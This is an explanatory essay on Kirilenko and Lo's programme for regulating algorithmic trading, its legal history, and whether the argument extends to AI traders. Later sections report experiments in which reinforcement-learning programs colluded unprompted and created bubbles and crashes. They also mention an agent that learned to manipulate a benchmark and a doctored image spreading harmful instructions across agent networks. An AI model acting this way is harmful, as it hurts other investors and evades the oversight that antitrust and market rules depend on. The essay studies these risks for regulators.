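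- **Safeguards-heavy.** People can't intervene fast enough in live trading, so regulators should encourage automatic safeguards at several levels, with human oversight as well. A firm would need software that blocks a bad order before it leaves the building, and its broker and the exchange would have checks of their own.
- **Transparency-rich.** Regulators should run their own "bots" to audit firms continuously. Ideally, firms would hand over every version of the source code that implements each rule, along with the data they used to test it, and the public might see it too. This seems to mean code that carries out a regulation, such as a limit on positions, rather than code that picks trades, but the wording leaves room for both.
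- **Platform-neutral.** Rules should not depend on particular operating systems, databases or hardware, because that would lock in old methods and protect established firms. A firm could build its systems however it liked, provided that they met the standard.

As evidence that this is realistic, Kirilenko and Lo point to the legal entity identifier, a machine-readable code for each entity in a financial transaction. A firm has to obtain a code and attach it to its trades, so a regulator's computer can add up the firm's trades across markets even if its name is spelled differently in each. This is a good example of rules written for machines, but a fairly easy one, because firms have much less reason to resist a registration number than an inspection of their software.

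Regulators have put parts of the programme into law, though mostly not because of the article. Before the article appeared, the SEC had already adopted the Market Access Rule, ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail and approved the price bands.

| Principle | Closest rule | Main requirement | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems-engineered | Regulation SCI (SEC) | Exchanges, clearing houses and large trading venues must test their systems, plan capacity and report failures | The SEC adopted it in 2014, proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest brokers, and withdrew that proposal in 2025 |
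| Safeguards-heavy | Market Access Rule (SEC) | Brokers must check orders automatically against credit and other limits before the orders reach an exchange | The SEC adopted it in 2010 |
| Safeguards-heavy | Limit up–limit down | Shares may trade only within a band around their recent average price | Exchanges began a pilot in 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019 |
| Safeguards-heavy and transparency-rich | EU rules on algorithmic trading (MiFID II) | Firms must test their algorithms, be able to cancel all orders at once, and describe their strategies to regulators on request | The rules took effect in January 2018 |
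| Transparency-rich | Consolidated Audit Trail (SEC) | Exchanges and brokers must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options to one database | The SEC ordered it in 2012, and brokers began reporting in 2020. In 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's order on how to fund it |
| Transparency-rich | Regulation AT (CFTC) | Automated futures traders would have had to control risks, test their systems and keep source code ready for inspection | The CFTC proposed it in 2015 and withdrew it in 2020 |
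| Platform-neutral | Electronic Trading Risk Principles (CFTC) | Futures exchanges must prevent, detect and limit disruptions by reasonable methods of their own choice | The CFTC adopted them in 2020 in place of Regulation AT |

The safeguards have the longest record, and it is mixed. The Market Access Rule already required automatic checks when Knight Capital failed in 2012, yet Knight, a large and technically advanced broker, lacked a working one. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. Regulators seldom discover such a gap before a failure, though they can punish the firm afterwards. Had Regulation SCI existed, it would have covered BATS and Nasdaq but not Knight, because it excludes brokers of that kind.

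Price bands are simpler because the exchange enforces them. For most large companies' shares, the band is normally 5 percent above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42, and if the price is stuck at either limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. This rule would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture. But on 24 August 2015 the bands led to nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and the pauses may have made it harder for arbitrageurs to bring those funds' prices back into line with the value of their holdings. The systems-engineered principle is meant to prevent this sort of problem, where a safeguard that works well for one share can cause trouble when it stops trading in hundreds of linked securities at different moments.

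The dispute over source code ended the most ambitious attempt at transparency. The CFTC's first draft of Regulation AT would have let its staff and the Department of Justice inspect trading code without a subpoena, as they can inspect a firm's ordinary records. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a government agency might leak it or lose it to hackers. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that required the commissioners to approve each request made without a subpoena, but this didn't settle the dispute. The principles that replaced Regulation AT in 2020 apply to exchanges and give regulators no right to inspect traders' code. The Consolidated Audit Trail records what firms did but not how their programs work. It also leaves out futures, so it would not have recorded Navinder Sarao's fake orders in the E-mini.

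### Lo's additions

By 2016, Lo was proposing more specific tools. He began with the law itself, which he and several colleagues had analysed as if it were software. They mapped the cross-references between sections to find the "core", the largest group in which a reader can get from any section to any other by following references. A change to one section in the core may affect all the rest. US banking law has an extremely large core, and Lo recommends simplifying it before adding more patches. Regulators are also slow to write new rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, required 390 new rules, and regulators had finished 267 by the end of 2015.

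Another proposal is to let safety requirements change with risk. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange already does this with margins, the deposits that futures traders must post against possible losses. Its software calculates how much a portfolio would lose in each of typically 16 scenarios and bases the deposit on the largest loss. Margins on currency futures have closely followed recent volatility. Lo wants regulators to apply the idea to the whole financial system. This is much harder because a regulator of the whole system has to allow for the effects of its own requirements, while an exchange can treat events elsewhere as given. Raising margins in a panic could force funds to sell and worsen the kind of selling spiral seen in August 2007.

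Lo also suggests an independent accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which studies transport accidents in the United States. The board can compel people to provide information but does not regulate anyone, so it is free to criticise the regulators. Courts can't use its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes those involved more willing to talk. After a USAir jet crashed in 1992, the board blamed a system-wide failure of de-icing procedures. The Flash Crash is a good argument for such a body. Lo notes that CFTC investigators missed Sarao's alleged spoofing because they had only a list of completed trades, which leaves out cancelled orders.

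His most unusual proposal would let firms pool secret data without showing it to one another or to a regulator. Suppose three banks have real-estate exposures of $40 billion, $25 billion and $35 billion. Each bank picks a random number. The first adds its number to its exposure and passes on the total, and the other two add their own exposures and numbers in turn. The total then goes round again, and each bank subtracts its random number, which leaves the combined exposure of $100 billion.

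| Bank | Exposure | Mask | Total after adding both | Total after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 17 | 57 | 138 |
| Second | 25 | 8 | 90 | 130 |
| Third | 35 | 30 | 155 | 100 |

The final figure, 100, is the true sum of the exposures, and no bank has announced its own. But the first and third banks could cheat by comparing the totals they saw to work out the second bank's exposure. The total rose from 57 to 90 when the second bank added its exposure and mask, so the two add up to 33. The total fell from 138 to 130 when the bank removed its mask, so the mask was 8 and the exposure 25. Lo and two colleagues have designed versions that he describes as cheat-proof, and tested one on the property loans of three large US banks. No version can make a bank report truthfully, so examiners would still have to check.

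If hedge funds had reported their holdings in enough detail, pooled totals might have shown them in 2007 that too many of them held the same positions. The totals would not have helped with the failures at Knight or Nasdaq, because they show exposures, not faulty code.

### Critics on both sides

In *Beyond Regulation*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Bell (2015) argues against further regulation of high-frequency trading in general rather than against Financial Regulation 2.0. US regulators have been trying since the 1970s to keep prices consistent across trading venues and to spread information evenly, and the problems persist. Bell thinks that each new rule only moves the advantage to somebody else, and that a punitive regulator gives firms a reason to hide their mistakes. She repeats a former trader's story about a colleague who swapped a plus and a minus sign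 in a program. The firm lost $3 million in the 52 seconds before anyone realised, and could have gone bankrupt if the program had kept running.

Bell wants firms to report such errors confidentially to a neutral third party, as US airline crews report theirs to NASA. If an autopilot veers off course once at each of four airlines, each crew thinks the event was a one-off, and only someone who collects all four reports can spot the fault. This would complement Lo's investigator, since it would catch mistakes that never became accidents. It is less convincing as a substitute for regulation. Bell notes that aviation authorities may punish people who fail to report an error, so cooperation depends partly on a regulator with the power to punish. She also points out that regulatory restrictions on air transport grew by about 2.5 percent from 1997 to 2012, against 23 percent for securities and related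 activities. But that period includes the financial crisis, which would have brought new financial rules however well firms and regulators worked together.

The law professor Yesha Yadav argues in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015) that algorithmic trading harms markets even when nothing breaks. Programmers must decide in advance how an algorithm will respond, and because the next few seconds are easier to model than the next few years, they have a reason to concentrate on short-term price moves. Investors who research companies in depth also earn less from it, because fast traders detect their orders and trade ahead of them. If research pays less, investors will do less of it, and share prices will become a poorer guide to which companies deserve capital.

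Some of the evidence that Yadav cites fits this account. In a sample of 30 high-frequency traders in the E-mini, Adam Clark-Joseph found eight that made money on their aggressive orders overall but lost money on the smallest ones, as if paying to learn where the market was going. Another study put the extra cost to the average institutional investor at $10,000 a day or more. Yadav acknowledges that other studies find little harm, and the autoquoting study found that quotes carried more information after algorithmic trading increased. Both findings could be right, since prices can reflect today's news faster but reflect less long-term research. But the last step in the argument, that lower profits lead to less research, rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

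Yadav acknowledges that this would be hard to fix. Regulators could slow trading down, but they would have to decide how fast is too fast, and traders might leave for unregulated venues. Companies could publish information more often, but this would burden them and might produce mostly noise. She also suggests that traders disclose their algorithms only to regulators, who could then study what the models collectively fail to capture. This goes further than Kirilenko and Lo's transparency principle, read narrowly, because regulators would need the code that picks the trades. It would also revive the dispute that defeated Regulation AT.

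## Does the argument apply to AI systems that trade?

Kirilenko and Lo do not discuss AI or machine learning. The algorithms in their article follow rules that people wrote, which is why investigators could find the exact code behind Knight Capital's losses. With two newer kinds of trading program, nobody writes down when to buy and when to sell. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out trades, records what they earn and gradually settles on a strategy. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from enormous amounts of text, and a firm can describe the task to it and ask for a decision.

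The article's argument relies on four mechanisms: computers act too fast for people to supervise them, many traders hold similar positions, competition rewards firms that drop safeguards, and sensible decisions by individual firms produce bad results when combined. Experiments suggest that learning systems can make the last problem worse. The evidence on similar positions is mixed, and there is little direct evidence on speed or safeguards.

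### How much AI trades today

Some firms already trade with reinforcement learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it, and that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real markets. LLM agents that trade on their own seem to be much rarer. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while, though traders have an obvious interest in thinking so. The share of Americans who say they use AI to help manage their money rose from 10 to 55 percent in a year, according to a TD Bank figure quoted by Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor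 Andrew W. Lo*.

Official bodies have mostly issued warnings. Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, sorted the main concerns in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a talk at a conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned about many firms relying on the same models. The International Monetary Fund covered herding in a report that year, and the Bank of England covered market concentration in a 2025 report. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could cause herding and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025).

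Bank of England officials became more specific about the risks in 2026. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that this might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee added collusion and threats to liquidity to the list of risks (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

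All of these are scenarios, and no market disruption of 2026 appears to have been traced to AI agents. That absence is only weak evidence of safety, because few agents trade unsupervised and causes can take years to emerge. For example, US prosecutors did not charge Navinder Sarao until five years after the Flash Crash.

### Speed and supervision

Learning doesn't make a computer faster. An LLM often needs seconds to produce an answer, which is very slow for high-frequency trading. A reinforcement-learning program can respond quickly, since most of its computation happens during training.

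The bigger change is that a person who steps in will find it harder to work out what is wrong. Knight's staff had readable code and still took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. A learned strategy may have no faulty line of code to find, so staff would have to judge whether a strange series of trades was an error or a good idea they didn't understand. They could still switch the program off, but they might hesitate longer.

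### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the paper behind their talk, Hansen and Lee gave LLMs a test that 32 financial professionals had taken in an experiment published in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and receives a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Herding means following earlier traders and ignoring the signal. Hansen and Lee ran four sessions of eight rounds for each version of the test and averaged the decisions of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

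In the first version, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed, and traders always do best to follow their own signals. In the second version, the value has changed in only 15 percent of cases. Informed traders know when this has happened, but the market maker doesn't and so adjusts the price too slowly. Copying earlier buyers can then be profitable.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | LLMs | LLMs with guidance on maximising profit |
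|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, first version | 46% | 61% | – |
| Followed own signal, second version | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded, second version | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles, but the middle column is less reassuring than it looks, because the models in the second version were partly just ignoring useful information. After four purchases, one sale and one pass, the price was about 62. With a bad signal, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30, based on a 30 percent chance that it was worth 100, and chose to sell. If it had taken the earlier purchases into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought.

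The last column matters more for real markets, because a trading firm would presumably give its models guidance on making the best decision. When Hansen and Lee added this guidance, the models' average expected profit per decision rose from 3.80 to 14.95, and the models herded in almost half of all decisions. So the result that favors AI over human traders depends on leaving out the guidance, which reduces expected profit to about a quarter. The herding was profitable for each trader and can help prices adjust faster, but it also concentrates trades on one side of the market.

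### Similar models, similar mistakes

Traders can also end up with similar positions without copying anyone, as the hedge funds did in August 2007. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this risk out by giving their traders separate private signals, but real agents may read the same news with the same model.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that markets can produce good prices from poor traders as long as the traders' errors are independent. Suppose 100 traders each have a 10 percent chance of misreading some news. If their errors are independent, about ten get it wrong and the rest can trade against them. If all 100 use the same model, there is a 10 percent chance that they all get it wrong and nobody is left to take the other side.

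LLMs have odd weaknesses that could cause shared errors. When Hansen and Lee labelled good signals green and bad ones red, the models followed their signals 99 percent of the time. When they swapped the colors, the figure fell to 51 percent, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded the wrong way on both signals. A human trader with clear instructions would be unlikely to make that mistake so often.

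But the models did not all behave alike. In the first version of the herding test, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37 percent. *Machine Spirits* (2026), in which groups of six LLM traders traded for fifty periods in a classic laboratory market, also found that behavior varied widely across models. The economist Sophia Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that replacing one type of AI with another could reverse an experiment's outcome. Her reinforcement-learning agents were strongly biased towards leaving early, while LLMs performed well in the same conditions. She calls this a new form of model risk. These differences also mean that a market with several kinds of AI may be fairly diverse, and that the danger depends on how many firms choose the same one.

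### Collusion that nobody programmed

Dou and colleagues studied what happens when several learning programs trade against each other. In their study, two speculators know what an asset is worth and profit by trading before the price reaches that value. The price gets there faster when they trade more.

Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every share bought raises the price by one cent. If each speculator does what is best for itself, each will buy 400 shares. The price will rise by $8, and each will make $4 a share, or $1,600. If each bought only 300 shares, the price would rise by only $6, and each would make $1,800. But then either could cheat by buying 450 shares, which would earn the cheat $2,025 and leave the other with $1,350.

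Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every trade in every situation. It usually picks the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and after each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

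The programs could not communicate, and neither had any information that the other existed. Their only inputs were the previous price and the values of the previous and current assets. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only once both strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

In a market with little random trading, the programs earned about 10 percent more than competing speculators would. In the example above, holding back could raise profits by at most 12.5 percent. The programs had learned to trade gently if the last price had moved moderately and aggressively if it had moved a lot. The aggressive trading works as a punishment because cheating moves the price. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the punishment sustained it.

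When there is a lot of random trading, prices reveal too little for this to work, but the programs still made extra profits. Dou and colleagues call the reason "artificial stupidity". If a program trades heavily and gets a poor result by chance, it underestimates the profit from heavy trading and stops trying it, so it never corrects the estimate. If the result is good by chance, it keeps trading heavily and soon corrects the overestimate. Both programs therefore end up trading too cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution. In both kinds of market, higher extra profits came with lower liquidity and less accurate prices.

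Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the programs had none. He has a point about the word, especially for the timid programs, and Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers would not call that case collusion. But the harm to other investors is the same whatever the name. The lack of an agreement also matters legally, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and these programs had neither.

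This is probably the best evidence that learning strengthens the article's fourth mechanism. Each program did what its owner would want, and the market as a whole got worse. It is also an example of behavior that nobody specified. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of how AI agents could cause harm by interacting, describes another example, in which a reinforcement-learning agent trained only to make money learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. Laws against spoofing depend on intent, so they will be difficult to apply to such an agent.

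In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their programs the ability to plan ahead. Goldstein (2026) reported at a European Central Bank forum that the programs learned to buy together until they had created a bubble and then to sell together, causing something like a crash. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) says that the victims are investors who buy because prices have been rising.

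None of these experiments can show how likely such behavior is in a real market. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach stable strategies. At one trade a second around the clock, that would take between eight months and about 1,600 years, and real markets don't stay the same for that long. Firms can train programs in simulators instead, but these two programs had learned from each other throughout, whereas rival firms would normally train theirs separately. The extra profits also shrink as the number of speculators grows.

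Goldstein argues that it is easier to generalise from experiments on algorithms than from experiments on people. This is plausible for the traders, since a firm could use the same algorithm, but the market in the experiment is still invented. He also says that a lack of data makes it hard to study AI trading in real markets, so for now there is no good way to check whether the results hold there.

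### Competition and safeguards

The only support for the third mechanism is an argument from incentives. An automatic check on an order takes a tiny fraction of a second, yet Kirilenko and Lo thought that firms would be tempted to skip it. Asking a person to approve each of an AI agent's trades takes much longer, so a firm that stopped asking would gain more. But a firm that fears rogue agents has a good reason to keep a person involved, and traders' comments in November 2026 suggest that many firms still do. It is hard to predict whether they will continue once a rival makes money without one.

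### Lo on AI advisers

In recent years Lo has commented mainly on AI that advises individuals. In July 2025 he predicted that LLMs would be technically able to make real investment decisions for clients within five years, according to InvestmentNews' *MIT’s Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money in five years* (2025). In June 2026 he told Woods that letting AI agents invest independently "would be a bad mistake at this time", though he thinks it will happen eventually.

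Lo's main worry about AI advisers is responsibility rather than skill. A human adviser has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client first, and can face fines, lawsuits or prosecution for breaching it. An AI model has nothing to lose, so in Lo's words the duty "has no teeth". A broker could also instruct its model to favor products that pay commissions. Lo wants to build an adviser that always puts the client first and release it free to the public. He plans to train it on US laws, regulations and court cases, which he calls a fossil record of the ways people have cheated investors.

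Such training could teach a model what cheating looks like, but it wouldn't give a cheated client anyone to sue. Holding the firm that offers the adviser responsible seems more practical, much as the SEC fined Knight when its software failed. That is harder with a general chatbot whose maker never agreed to act as an adviser. A fiduciary duty also protects each client separately, so it wouldn't prevent a million people's perfectly loyal advisers, all built on the same model, from giving the same good advice to sell on the same morning.

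### The Flash Crash as a precedent in AI safety

Writers on AI safety cite the Flash Crash as an early case of harm from interacting machines. Hammond and colleagues group flash crashes with power blackouts as network failures, which can do damage even when every part works as intended. They expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than today's networks, with many of the agents running on a few similar models.

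*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accepts that trading algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it, but goes further by suggesting that AI agents would have more flexible ways to exploit such a situation, or might even set one off deliberately. Its account of the algorithms' role is fair to the high-frequency traders, but the program that sold 75,000 E-minis was also an algorithm, and a very simple one. The crash is therefore good evidence that machines don't need to be clever to cause trouble together, but much weaker evidence about what clever ones would do.

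The recovery is also unusual. All E-mini orders passed through one exchange, which could pause trading for everybody at once. Buyers had a rough idea of what shares were worth and came back within minutes, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. But Knight could not get most of its mistaken trades cancelled and had to sell the shares at a loss. Outside markets, there may be no way to pause everything at once, and nobody can undo a leaked secret or a blackout. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. Few activities move as fast as trading, though, so people may have more time to step in.

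### Which of the four principles still work?

Safeguards are the part of the argument that applies best to AI systems, because a limit on orders works no matter what produced them. Knight's $2 million limit would have prevented most of the damage if a program had enforced it, and it would work the same way on an AI agent. But safeguards catch only trades that look wrong individually. The colluding programs traded too little, so no limit on orders would have stopped them.

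Systems engineering still makes sense but becomes harder, because a firm can test its own agent thoroughly and still learn little about how it will behave among other firms' agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing and monitoring whole networks of agents, using a variety of models, and introducing updates gradually. Gradual updates would be a sensible rule for trading, since an update to a popular model could change the behavior of many firms on the same day.

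Transparency needs the most rethinking. The code of a Q-learning program is a few lines long and contains nothing about collusion. The program stores what it has learned in a table, which in the main experiment has 46,500 entries (31 possible last prices, ten values for each of the two assets, and 15 possible trades). A regulator could read the whole table and still miss the problem, because it appears only when two such programs interact. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion learned numbers, which nobody can read in that way.

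Regulators could test behavior instead. Hiding the last price from the colluding programs revealed how they did it, and a regulator with access to firms' programs could run similar experiments. These would resemble the automated audits that Kirilenko and Lo proposed, but would test running programs rather than examine source code. LLMs can also produce written reasons for their decisions, which Hansen and Lee used to discover that their models were ignoring earlier trades. These reasons are useful clues, but they may not describe the real cause of a decision.

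*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which simulated a market of only LLM traders, suggests that regulators could go beyond inspection and require "cognitive guardrails" in the instructions that firms give their models. This might reduce known biases. But a firm could include the required wording and change the rest of its instructions, and the effect might vary between models.

That makes platform neutrality less attractive than it was in 2013. Regulators can still reasonably ignore a single firm's choice of technology. But if the type of AI affects how a market behaves under stress, and if firms that share a model make the same errors, regulators have to know which models firms use and how many firms use the same one.
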